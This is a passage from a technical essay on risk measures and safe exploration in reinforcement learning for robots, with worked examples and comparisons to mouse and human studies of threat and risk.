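The room has only two outcomes, so counting is easier. Take 1,000 visits with *p* = 0.005 and α = 0.1. The worst tenth consists of 100 visits, 5 that end in damage and 95 that go well. Their average is (5 × −990 + 95 × 10)/100 = −40, although the average over all 1,000 visits is +5. In general, as long as *p* is no larger than α, damage makes up a share *p*/α of the worst cases, so

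CVaR = *v* − (*p*/α)*L*

This is positive when *p* is below α*v*/*L*, which is 0.001 here. Setting α to 0.1 makes the robot ten times as strict as the expected-value rule.

CVaR is also equivalent to a form of pessimism. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) describe it as an ordinary average taken after an adversary has made bad outcomes more likely by a factor of at most 1/α. With α = 0.1, the robot treats a hazard of 0.005 as if it were 0.05, so the CVaR is again 10 − 50 = −40.

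Majumdar and Pavone argue for measures of this kind by imagining an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's risks. They propose six axioms for a sensible deposit. One is that two robots together should never need a larger deposit than the two would need separately. CVaR satisfies all six, but value at risk, which is what a chance constraint limits, violates this one. Suppose each robot has an independent 4% chance of losing 1,000. At the 5% level, the value at risk is zero for either robot alone but 1,000 for the pair, because the chance of at least one loss is 7.8%. The CVaR deposit is 800 for each robot and about 1,032 for the pair, less than the 1,600 they would need separately. The Basel Committee of banking regulators replaced value at risk with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014.

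To use CVaR, the robot needs to know the bad end of its distribution of outcomes, which Mahajan and Seymour note can take a lot of computation. The bad end can also be hard to observe. At a hazard of 0.001, a robot that has made fifty visits has probably never had an accident, so even its worst five visits look fine.

### The worst case

A robot that plans for the worst case picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, that outcome is −990 for any *p* above zero, so the robot refuses even a one-in-a-million hazard. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. However, they accept worst-case planning for low-level control, such as keeping a machine on a planned path.

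A milder version, the robust Markov decision process, takes the worst case over a set of plausible models but still averages over chance outcomes within each model. Someone has to choose that set, and the choice can change the decision. If the plausible range for *p* is 0.001 to 0.008, the worst average is +2 and the robot enters. If the range extends to 0.012, the worst average is −2 and the robot stays out.

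An agent can also be pessimistic about its own future actions. Mahajan and Seymour describe a learning rule that values a state as (1 − β) times the value of its best action plus β times the value of its worst. If a robot at a ledge can turn back for 0 or step off for −1,000, then with β = 0.1 and no discounting, the ledge is worth −100, the spot before it −10 and the spot before that −1. Psychologists have used this rule to explain how, in anxiety, fear spreads to situations far from the threat. A robot with a reliable controller would gain nothing from avoiding the spots that lead to the ledge.

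The table compares the rules on the same room, and adds what happens when the reward doubles.

| What the threshold limits | Highest *p* allowed | At *p* = 0.005 | Highest *p* if *v* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: maximise the average | 0.01 | Enters (average +5) | 0.02 |
| Expected accidents: 0.1 over 20 rooms, spread evenly | 0.005 | Enters, just | 0.005 |
| Chance of damage: 0.02 per room | 0.02 | Enters | 0.02 |
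| CVaR at α = 0.1, kept above zero | 0.001 | Stays out (CVaR −40) | 0.002 |
| Worst outcome, kept above zero | 0 | Stays out | 0 |

Only the average and CVaR let the robot take more risk for more reward, as Miller's rats and the Pac-Man players did. CVaR no longer allows this if the designer applies it to cost alone and caps it. A designer can also combine the measures. Falls that would damage the robot beyond repair call for a limit on the probability of one happening during the whole mission, while an expected-cost budget suits scrapes that a technician can repair. CVaR is most useful where a single accident might cost anything from 100 to 100,000.

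### How risk adds up

The total chance of harm grows with every visit, so a per-room limit does little to limit the risk of a whole mission. If the designer meant the 0.02 to cover a day of 20 independent rooms, the hazard in each room can be at most about 0.001, which is about twenty times as strict as allowing 0.02 per room.

Wachi and colleagues show that a hard cap on total cost is equivalent to capping each step at whatever remains of the budget. If a robot may lose 30 points of health on a mission and has already lost 12, it must not lose more than 18 on its next action. A designer who caps the total therefore gets a threshold that changes during the mission, even without a rule that adjusts it for hunger or battery level.

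With CVaR, grouping steps together can reverse the decision. One visit at *p* = 0.005 has a CVaR of −40, so a robot that assesses each visit separately never starts. Suppose instead that it assesses 1,000 such visits as a single series, and that the owner can repair it for 1,000 after each accident. The
average series has five accidents, and the worst tenth average about 9.2. The CVaR of the series is then roughly 10,000 − 9,200 = +800, so the robot goes ahead.

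### Committing to a risk level or reapplying it

A robot that uses CVaR over several steps also needs a rule for setting α at each step. Gagne and Dayan (2021) compare three such rules in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*. In their example, the first move has a 90% chance of leading to a final reward of 2 and a 10% chance of leading to a state B. At B, the agent can take a certain 0 or gamble on a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2.

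At the start, an agent with α = 0.1 considers only the worst tenth of cases, which are exactly those that reach B. Gambling there gives an average of 0.7 and playing safe gives 0, so the agent plans to gamble. If it applies α = 0.1 afresh on reaching B, it considers only the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes, which is −2, and plays safe instead. Gagne and Dayan call reapplying the same α in this way *fixed* CVaR. It is inconsistent over time, meaning that the agent does not carry out its original plan.

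*Precommitted* CVaR avoids the inconsistency by adjusting α as events unfold. Reaching B has already used up the bad luck the agent was guarding against, so α rises there from 0.1 to 1 and the agent gambles as planned. *Nested* CVaR is also consistent, but it reapplies the same α at every step to the CVaR of the next step, instead of to the full range of final outcomes, so its caution compounds. In an extended version of the example, a loss of −5 follows four successive one-in-ten events. Its probability from the start is 1 in 10,000, but each event falls within the worst tenth of its own step, so the nested agent takes a certain loss of −4 to avoid it.

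Gagne and Dayan also simulated an agent on a grid above a lava pit. The reward was 3 for reaching the goal on the right-hand side, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling in. Moves to the right were twice as likely to slip downwards. At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent headed for the goal from every square. The fixed agent set out for the goal but turned back if it slipped, and the nested agent quit immediately.

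In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a player earns a little money for each pump of a virtual balloon and loses it all if the balloon bursts. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024), in *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, found that precommitment makes an agent more cautious in this task for any α below 1.

An invented example shows why. Each pump earns 1 and bursts the balloon with probability 0.1, and α starts at 0.5. Of 100 balloons, the precommitted player considers only the worst 50. Ten of those burst on the first pump, leaving 40 among the 90 survivors, so α falls to 0.44. After another successful pump it is 0.38. α keeps falling because each pump the balloon survives is good luck. The best precommitted plan is to stop after three pumps. A nested player keeps α at 0.5, treats each burst as twice as likely as it is, and stops after four pumps (a fifth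 would neither help nor hurt).

A robot working along a row of rooms, any of which could end its mission, is like the balloon player, while a robot that can recover after being knocked off course is more like the agent on the grid. The designer therefore can't reuse a value of α from one form of CVaR in another, or assume that the nested form is safer.

### When the robot does not know the hazard

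So far the robot has known *p*. If it has only a belief about *p*, it faces epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty. On a single visit, this difference doesn't affect the overall chance of damage. A room with a known hazard of 0.005 is as likely to damage the robot on that visit as a room with a 10% chance of having a hazard of 0.05 and a 90% chance of having none.

They differ over 20 visits. Suppose the owner repairs the robot after each accident and it keeps going regardless:

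| Over 20 visits | Known hazard of 0.005 | 10% chance of 0.05, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accidents | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| Average accidents in the worst 2% of cases | 1.2 | 2.5 |

An expected-cost budget ranks the rooms equally, a chance constraint favours the uncertain room, and CVaR favours the known one. The rankings differ because accidents in the uncertain room come in clusters, all caused by the same unsafe feature of the room.

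A sensible robot would learn from its first accident. Rigter and colleagues model this with a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which adds the robot's history, and so its current belief, to the state, letting the robot plan around what it might learn. They prove that maximising the CVaR of total reward in this setting guards against both uncertainty about which model of the world is right and chance within each model. The imaginary adversary divides a budget of 1/α between making bad models more likely and making bad luck more likely within each model.

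One test of the idea used a betting game. A player started with 10 units of money and could make up to six bets without knowing the chance of winning. The prior put the average chance at about 91% by mixing games the player would nearly always win with a few the player would nearly always lose. Under that prior, the chance of losing six times in a row is about 1.9%. A player who treated every bet as an independent 91% chance would calculate it as less than one in a million.

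A planner that ignored risk finished a betting game with 59 units on average but had nothing in the worst 3% of games. Rigter and colleagues' planner, set to protect against the worst 3% of outcomes (α = 0.03), hardly bet and kept its 10 units almost every time. A third planner used the same α but averaged over the possible games before planning. It finished with 16 units on average and still lost everything in the worst 3% of games. In a driving task, Rigter and colleagues' planner raised the average return in the worst 3% of trips from 5.6 to 23.5 but lowered the overall average from 50 to 30. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task, so their method does not yet scale to large problems.

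### What choices reveal about the measure

Gagne and Dayan fitted CVaR to existing data from 792 people who had done the two-step task, to see whether people weigh bad outcomes in this way. On each of 200 trials, a person chose between two symbols, each of which usually led to a different pair of options, and then chose an option from the pair they reached, which either paid or did not. The chances of payment drifted over time, so options that a person had not tried lately became more uncertain.

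A model with CVaR fitted better than one based on averages for 40.2% of the people, many of whom had an α below 0.2, though the improvement over the whole group was small. The usual analysis had described these people as slow to learn or prone to repeating their last choice, but risk aversion can look similar. In a simulation, an agent that used averages abandoned a failing option on trial 10, while one with α = 0.1 kept choosing it until trial 13 because it was less sure about the alternative. The stakes were tiny and nobody risked harm, so these values of α are weak evidence of how the same people would behave near a ledge. The task was also too simple to distinguish the fixed, precommitted and nested forms of CVaR, which produced equivalent results.

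Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits*, asked people to choose between decks of cards, some of which had the same average but different spreads. In samples of 79 and 91 people, a model that learned the whole distribution and then applied CVaR fitted best. Its risk setting correlated at 0.81 with how often a person chose the deck with the wider spread. But a simpler model, with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.77. A person who learns more from disappointments than from pleasant surprises will avoid variable options even without representing the worst tenth of outcomes. People also tended to prefer the wider deck when both decks were better than average and the narrower one when both were worse, so they were not consistently averse to risk.

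An animal's choices in a single room can fit several explanations. Suppose it enters a room worth 10 whenever the hazard is below 0.001. It might be using CVaR with α = 0.1 and a loss of 1,000. It might be maximising its average reward, either with a loss of 10,000 or with a loss of 1,000 and a belief that the hazard is ten times its true value. Or it might have a fixed limit of 0.001. If the experimenter doubles the reward and the animal now accepts hazards up to 0.002, the fixed limit is ruled out, but the other three explanations all predict this change.

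The same difficulty has come up with real animals. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* applied nested CVaR to mice and could not distinguish risk aversion from pessimistic prior beliefs. Longer tasks could narrow the options, because the forms of CVaR prescribe different behaviour after good or bad luck. Gagne and Dayan suggest basing such experiments on their lava grid, where the key observation would be whether a subject that slips towards the pit carries on or turns back.

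## Holding the limit while the agent learns

A robot that learns on the job starts without knowing which actions would break its limit, whichever measure of risk the designer has chosen. A finished policy that averages 0.1 accidents a day is little comfort if the robot had forty accidents on the way to it. Researchers in *safe exploration* try to keep the robot within its limit during learning as well. Their methods fall into four main families:

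| Family | What the designer supplies | What the theory promises | Does the promise cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing violations | A cost signal and a budget | Average cost within the budget | No, only the final policy |
| Growing a certified safe set | A safe starting area, and limits on noise and on how abruptly safety changes | Every state the robot visits is safe, with high probability | Yes |
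| Overriding actions | A test for danger and a fallback action | The robot stays in the safe region | Yes, if the test and the fallback both work from the start |
| Planning around a cautious policy | A policy that is already safe, and a limit on the model's errors | Average cost within the budget in every episode, with high probability | Yes |

### Putting a price on violations

Lagrangian methods turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one by charging the agent for harm. If *R* is the average reward, *C* the average cost and *b* the budget, the agent maximises

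*R* − λ(*C* − *b*)

and the algorithm adjusts the price λ after each batch of experience:

new λ = old λ + η(*C* − *b*), but never below zero

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned penalty for constraint violation, which rises while the agent is over budget and can fall once the agent is safely under it. The step size η sets how fast λ changes. The designer needs only a cost signal and a budget, and can add the method to almost any learning algorithm.

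However, λ rises only after the agent has gone over budget. Suppose a robot can enter ten ordinary rooms a day with a hazard of 0.005 each and five dangerous ones with a hazard of 0.1 each. Every room is worth 10, the budget is 0.1 accidents a day, and η is 50. The robot should skip the dangerous rooms once λ reaches 100, because the penalty for entering one is then 100 × 0.1 = 10, which cancels the room's value. But λ starts at zero, so the robot enters all fifteen rooms and has an average of 0.55 accidents a day. λ rises by 22.5 a day and passes 100 after five days. By then the robot has had 2.75 accidents on average, while its budget allowed 0.5.

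The penalty then starts to fall, because the ordinary rooms cause only half the accidents the limit allows. When it drops below 100, the robot goes back into the dangerous rooms for a day, which pushes the penalty up to 120. The robot then repeats a ten-day cycle of one dangerous day and nine cautious ones. It meets its limit of 0.1 accidents a day on average over the long run, but goes far over it every tenth day. This robot also knew every hazard and reacted to the penalty at once. A real learner has to estimate its accident rate from a few noisy runs and takes time to change its behaviour, which makes the swings worse.

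Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, blamed these swings for violations during training. They pointed out that the usual update works like an integral controller, which responds only to the accumulated error. They added terms that respond to the current error and to how fast the cost is changing, as a PID controller does.

Six years later the problem remains. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The ordinary Lagrangian method was in violation for 68% of training when the car had to push an object and 81% when it had to drive to a goal. The PID version reduced these figures to 62% and 72%.

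Zhang and colleagues' own version estimates the disturbance that the changing policy causes and corrects for it. It also tightens the budget gradually from the agent's initial cost level to the real limit, deliberately tolerating some violations early on. It was in violation for 42% and 47% of training. With another learning algorithm, TRPO, the figures were 29% and 34%, the lowest in the comparison. All these experiments were in simulation, where violations do no real harm.

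The final policy can exceed the limit too. *SGPC* (2026) reports tests with a cost limit of 5. One Lagrangian learner averaged 0.45 on a simulated four-legged robot. Another, a Lagrangian version of the algorithm TD3, finished with an average cost of 4.1 on a navigation task but 390 on a hopping robot. A designer therefore can't assume that a method that stays within its limit on one task will do so on another.

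Some researchers have replaced the single Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily violations are penalized, with a neural network that sets a multiplier for each state, so that the penalty could be larger for a risk near a stairwell than for one in a corridor. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that such a network makes the oscillation worse. The paper's method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect before the multiplier has adjusted.

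At each update, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) looks for the best policy close to the current one that it predicts will meet the limit, instead of slowly adjusting a penalty. The prediction is approximate, so violations can still happen, and the resulting policy may be too cautious to be useful. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compared the methods on seven tasks, counting only reward earned safely. On one navigation task, CPO was safe with probability 0.86 but had a safe reward of −1.3, while PPO with a Lagrangian penalty was safe with probability 0.47 and had a safe reward of 1.3. On a hopping task, CPO was safe with probability 1.0 and had one of the highest rewards.

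Replacing average cost with CVaR can also prevent an agent from learning from its successes. The simplest way to train on CVaR is to run many episodes, keep the worst fraction α and adjust the policy to improve those. With α = 0.05, the learner discards 95 of every 100 episodes, including all of its best ones. Suppose that a robot fails to reach a room in 90 of 100 episodes and gets a reward of 0, and in the other ten it finds a safe route and gets a reward of 10. The worst five episodes all have a reward of 0, so the robot can't use them to tell better actions from worse ones, and it learns nothing from the ten episodes in which it found the safe route.

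### Growing a certified safe set

A more cautious approach starts from a small area the designer knows is safe and enlarges it only when measurements justify the next step. It needs a graded measure of safety, such as the slope of the ground, so that the robot's readings get worse before anything goes wrong.

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, estimates this value with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and an error margin at every point. SafeOpt certifies a point as safe if the lower end of the margin is above the safety threshold. The margin extends βσ on either side of the estimate, where σ is the statistical uncertainty at that point and β is a multiplier. If the estimate is 0.3 above the threshold and σ is 0.1, then β = 2 puts the lower end 0.1 above the threshold and the robot may go there, while β = 4 puts it 0.1 below and the robot has to stay away.

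The safety guarantee therefore depends on choosing β correctly. The theory derives β from the measurement noise and the function's RKHS norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the theoretical value with a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. The older theoretical formulas were often so conservative that they could stop exploration. Better formulas reduce this problem, but they still require an upper limit on the norm of a function that nobody has measured yet.

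*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms that depend on such a limit cannot currently ensure safety in practice. It favours a method that needs only a bound on the noise and a Lipschitz constant, which is the most the safety value can change per unit of distance. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that these are usually unknown too, and that the Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Its algorithm estimates the norm from data and is designed to overestimate it.

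Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, apply the Lipschitz approach to an agent that has to travel between states, such as a Mars rover. The designer supplies a map divided into cells, exact knowledge of where each move leads, a safe starting area, a Lipschitz constant *L* and a limit on the noise. The algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, then repeats four steps:

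1. It estimates each cell's safety by averaging the measurements taken nearby and puts a margin around the estimate.
2. It certifies a new cell if the lower end of the margin at an already certified cell, minus *L* times the distance between them, is still above the threshold. The agent must also be able to reach the new cell and get back.
3. It sends the agent, through certified cells only, to the cell on the edge of the safe set with the widest margin.
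4. It adds the new measurements and starts again.

Once the margins are narrow enough, the agent stops exploring and collects reward inside the safe set. If the assumptions hold, the chance that it enters an unsafe cell at any point in the run is at most δ, which Murali and colleagues set to 0.05.

Their settings also show how a safe set can stop growing. They used *L* = 0.08, averaged over a radius of one cell and assumed a noise level of 0.04. On a map of 400 cells, their formula gives a margin of ±0.33 after one nearby measurement, ±0.14 after ten and ±0.10 after a hundred. It never falls to ±0.08, because readings from neighbouring cells may differ from the cell's own value by that much. Certifying the next cell requires another 0.08. An estimate therefore has to be more than 0.16 above the threshold before the algorithm can certify a neighbour, however much data the agent collects. In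 the Mars test the limit was a slope of 29°, which a margin of 0.16 lowers to about 21.5°. The agent could not extend its safe set from a cell that appeared steeper than that, even if the cell itself was safe.

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, a Gaussian-process method from 2020, on elevation data from a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain. CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP, because the time it needs to process each new measurement does not grow with the amount of data. CoLSafe-MDP entered no unsafe cells and SNO-MDP entered one, but a single violation on one map is weak evidence about how often either method fails. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified cells for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the grid they describe has only 1,600 cells, so the first figure cannot be a count of distinct cells. On a smaller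 artificial map, both methods avoided violations and earned similar rewards, but CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations because it expands its safe set more cautiously.

This approach works better on a slope than on a staircase. At the top of a staircase, the floor goes from safe to unsafe within a centimetre or so. If the designer chooses *L* for ordinary floors, the robot may certify the space beyond the top step as safe, but an *L* chosen for staircases lets it certify only about a centimetre at a time, even in an empty corridor.

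### Overriding the action

A shield doesn't restrict how the agent learns, but it checks each action before the robot carries it out and substitutes a safer one if the action fails. A barrier function does this for continuous movement by limiting how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe region. One simple version limits a robot *x* metres from a ledge to a speed of *x* metres per second. The robot must slow down as it gets closer, to 0.1 metres per second at 10 centimetres, so in theory it never reaches the edge.

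This works only if the robot can brake hard enough. At 2 metres from the ledge, the rule requires it to decelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If a wet floor allows only 0.8, the robot needs 2.5 metres to stop and goes over the ledge, even though it obeyed the speed limit until it began to brake. The guarantee covers training from the first step, but it depends on how accurately the designer has modelled the floor.

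When no such model exists, the system can learn when to intervene. A safety critic estimates the chance that an action will lead to harm, and a recovery policy takes over when the estimate is too high. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) points out that a safety critic needs data on unsafe events before it can predict them. A learned override is therefore least reliable at the start of training, when the robot most needs it.

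Lim and colleagues' own method learns only from a behaviour policy that they assume stays within a safe set, and it penalises the learner for moving away from that policy. This avoids unsafe exploration if the assumption is true, but they acknowledge that ensuring it may be difficult in some environments. In practice, they allow a small probability of unsafe visits. The learner also gets no data from outside the safe set, so only the penalty discourages it from going there.

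An override can keep a robot safe without helping it learn its task. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot a backup that only braked when the robot was in danger. The robot stayed within its safety limit but learned more slowly than one whose backup already had a rough method for reaching the goal.

### Planning around a cautious policy

SOOPER, a method from Wendl and colleagues, uses a backup of that more useful kind. The designer supplies a mediocre but safe "prior policy", which might come from a simulator or old data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic prediction of the cost still to come if the robot takes the action and then hands over to the prior policy. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over.

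SOOPER makes its cost estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty for the model's uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 15 and a car has already used 6. SOOPER predicts that passing close to an obstacle will cost another 4, and the uncertainty penalty is 7. The total is 17, so the prior policy drives instead. After more experience nearby, the penalty might fall to 2, which would bring the total down to 12, and the car may pass.

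The robot practises in its own learned model of the world, where unsafe attempts do no damage. A practice run ends as soon as the prior policy would have taken over, and the robot receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there. This gives the robot a reason to avoid triggering the prior policy wherever it can do better safely. When Wendl and colleagues removed this feature in two tasks, costs stayed high. The robot also gets a bonus for visiting places where its model is uncertain, without which it might never find the evidence that would let it do more.

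Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They also prove that the policy approaches the best safe one. The proof assumes random noise of a known form, known Lipschitz constants, a prior policy that is safe under every plausible model, and a known limit on the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues called that last assumption a central obstacle to using SafeOpt in the real world. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues used a set of neural networks and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty.

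SOOPER stayed within its limits in all five simulated tasks where the robot's body or surroundings behaved differently from those the prior policy had trained on. Two standard constrained learners started from the same prior policies but had no guarantee of staying within the limits during training. SOOPER performed at least as well on every task as the other methods that stayed within the limits. The proof does not cover random disturbances to its actions, but SOOPER coped with those too.

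*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the uncertainty penalty with a set of sampled models. Its method, SBSRL, accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost is within the limit, less a margin, in every model. Suppose five models predict costs of 9, 11, 12, 8 and 16 for a policy, and the limit is 15. The average is 11.2, so an agent that checks only the average would accept the policy. SBSRL rejects it because the fifth model predicts a cost above the limit. In two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within its limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks.

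SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint. The chosen policy must pass through enough uncertainty to teach the agent something. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the constraint has no effect. When no safe policy can meet the constraint, the agent has learned enough and stops exploring.

The safety proof requires enough sampled models for at least one to be close to the truth. For a system with seven state variables, a norm limit of 2 and a 5% chance of failure, Vignola and colleagues' formula requires more than 3.6 million models. They used 30 in the balancing tasks and five in the neural-network version. They describe the formula as a worst case and found that far fewer models were enough in practice. The proof also does not cover the way they sampled models in their main experiments, and the neural-network version has no guarantee. The proof therefore shows that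 the idea works under ideal conditions, and the experiments are separate evidence that it works on these tasks.

Even the ideal version can only find safe policies that are connected to its starting policies by a continuous series of safe changes. For example, a robot facing a gap in the floor is safe if it stops before the gap or jumps across at full speed, but at any speed in between it falls in. If its starting policy is to stop and it only makes gradual, safe changes to its speed, it will never learn to jump.

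### Physical robots and vision-language-action policies

Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both tested their methods on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them hard. The car made 60 control decisions a second, with delays in its steering and position measurements. In five runs, SOOPER started from a policy trained in a simulator and roughly doubled its reward while staying within the budget throughout. In three runs, SBSRL started from 25,000 recorded steps of safe but mediocre driving and learned for 75 episodes. It also improved on its starting policy and stayed within its budget, while the version that relied on an average prediction had higher costs.

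Cost in these experiments was the energy lost in collisions, and Vignola and colleagues set the budget to allow light contact with the tyres. A limit on average cost suits such bumps better than it would falls that destroy the robot. Both methods assume someone returns the robot to a starting position after every episode.

Researchers have begun to apply constrained training to vision-language-action policies, large neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains such a policy inside a learned video model, which predicts what the robot's camera would see, and uses a Lagrangian constraint to balance task success against safety. The robot can make its early mistakes in predicted video instead of in the real world, but this protects the robot during training only if the video model predicts dangerous outcomes correctly. On a real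 Franka robot arm, the trained policy had the best average rates of task success and of safe success across five tasks.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) argues that Lagrangian training of these policies often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its method learns to estimate, from camera images, the states from which the robot can still stay safe. Inside that region the robot pursues reward, and near the edge it concentrates on recovery, so it does not have to trade reward against safety constantly. Most robot video has no danger labels, so a vision-language model scores the images against a written list of criteria. The boundary of the safe region therefore depends on how well that model recognises danger in the images.

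### What the animal has that these methods lack

A shield resembles a Pavlovian reflex, because it replaces a dangerous action without considering the reward. A Lagrange multiplier is more like a learned aversion, because it grows after harm and the agent weighs the resulting penalty against reward. But an ordinary Lagrangian agent has only one multiplier for all situations, whereas a rat can learn to be wary of one particular grid or sound.

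A penalty on harm can reproduce part of what Yeates and colleagues found when they silenced the vCA3 pathway. If the penalty dropped from 100 to 10, an agent would accept more risk for a reward, as their rats did, but it would still avoid a place that offered only harm, because any positive penalty is enough to deter it. This result alone therefore does not require a separate system for conflict.

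Changing a penalty does not make an agent stop and inspect, and none of the four standard families has a stage like the halt and risk assessment in Gray and McNaughton's theory. A braking shield halts the robot but gathers no information, and SOOPER's prior policy continues more cautiously. CoLSafe-MDP does investigate, but it does so because its margains are wide, in a phase that ignores reward, so it will survey a corner that contains nothing useful as readily as one that leads to the goal. SBSRL requires a minimum amount of uncertainty along the whole route, whether or not reward and threat conflict anywhere on it.

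A designer who wants the missing stage has to add it, and SOOPER's test before each action is a natural place to do so. In the car example, the total of 17 exceeded the budget of 15 only because of the uncertainty penalty of 7. Stopping for a closer look at the obstacle would have been worthwhile because it could have changed the decision. If the predicted cost alone had exceeded the budget, with no uncertainty in the prediction, a closer look would not have helped.

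## Setting the starting level of caution

Safe-exploration methods such as SOOPER and CoLSafe-MDP need a safe policy or a safe starting area to begin. Someone therefore has to decide how dangerous the robot should assume an unfamiliar place is. Before the robot first visits a room, its estimate of the danger there comes entirely from its hazard prior, which is the hazard level it assumes and its confidence in that assumption. An estimate that is too low may lead the robot to break on its first visit, while one that is too high may keep it from ever entering and learning that the room is safe.

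### Mice and a new object

Mice have the same problem when something new appears in a familiar place. Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022), in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, let mice explore an empty box, 60 centimetres square, for 25 minutes a day on two days. They then taped an inert object, usually a toy made of building blocks, to the floor near one corner and filmed each mouse for 25 minutes a day on at least four more days.

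All 26 mice began by approaching the object with the nose forward and the tail behind, then retreating, which Akiti and colleagues regard as risk assessment. Some mice later let their tails come closer to the object than their noses, which the researchers call engagement, while others kept their tails behind for entire sessions. The differences between mice lasted for days. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated at 0.87 with the time on the second day and at 0.66 with the fourth. The first-day time did not correlate significantly with time spent in that corner before the object arrived, so the differences were reactions to the object and not a general liking for the corner.

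Part of the difference seems to come from dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Mice with larger dopamine responses there spent less time near the object. When Akiti and colleagues destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to this region, mice spent more time near the object and exposed their tails more often, although they still kept their tails behind them at first.

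Akiti and colleagues explain this with a model in which a mouse starts with an estimate of threat based on how conspicuous the object is. Because nothing bad happens, the estimate eventually falls to zero. But the mouse also learns to expect the assumed threat earlier in its approach, so its wariness on the way to the object rises before it falls. If its wariness passes a limit, the mouse stops visiting and never finds out that the object is harmless.

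Reward seems to have a different starting value. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responded strongly to new cues from the start, whereas dopamine in the ventral striatum responded to a cue only after the researchers had paired it with a reward. But the tail of the striatum also responded to rewarding and neutral stimuli, so its signal is a crude guide to danger. A robot that judged danger by how much things stand out would be wary of harmless objects like a bright toy and miss dangerous ones like an unlit stairwell.

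### A model of the visits

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Risking your Tail*, explain the same 26 mice's behaviour as planning under uncertainty. The final version is titled *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*. Their simulated mouse starts in a "nest", which stands for anywhere away from the object. It can stay there or visit the object, either cautiously (tail behind) or confidently (tail exposed). A visit lasts two, three or four turns. The mouse also allows for an imaginary predator that may detect it at the object. If detected, the mouse either escapes or dies.

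A confident visit yields more information per turn, but a mouse that the predator detects during one is less likely to escape. Considering only a single turn and average outcomes, confidence pays when

*r*₁ − *r*₂ > *h*(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*D*

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for confident and cautious approach, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the respective chances of dying after detection, *h* is the chance of detection, and *D* is the loss from dying. If confident approach adds 1 to the reward and 0.1 to the chance of dying after detection, and *D* is 100, the mouse should switch to confident approach once *h* falls below 0.1.

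The hazard *h* rises the longer the mouse stays, as if the predator were gradually noticing it, and resets when the mouse goes back to the nest. This gives the mouse a reason to make repeated short visits instead of one long one. For a mouse that has stayed τ turns,

*h*_τ = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃)…(1 − θ_τ)

where each θ is the risk that one more turn adds. The first turn adds none.

The mouse doesn't know the θs, so it estimates each one with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. The distribution works like a tally of *a* harmful visits and *b* safe ones, with an estimated risk of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each safe visit adds 1 to *b* for every turn it covered. The starting tally is the prior, and the larger it is, the less each new visit changes the estimate.

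Suppose a mouse starts with estimates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 for θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄ and then makes ten safe visits of two turns each. With a loose prior for θ₂ (*a* = 1, *b* = 4), its estimate of θ₂ falls to 1/15, or 0.07. With a firm one (*a* = 20, *b* = 80), it falls only to 20/110, or 0.18. The estimated hazard changes as follows:

| | Two turns | Three turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any visit | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
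| After ten short visits, loose prior | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| After ten short visits, firm prior | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

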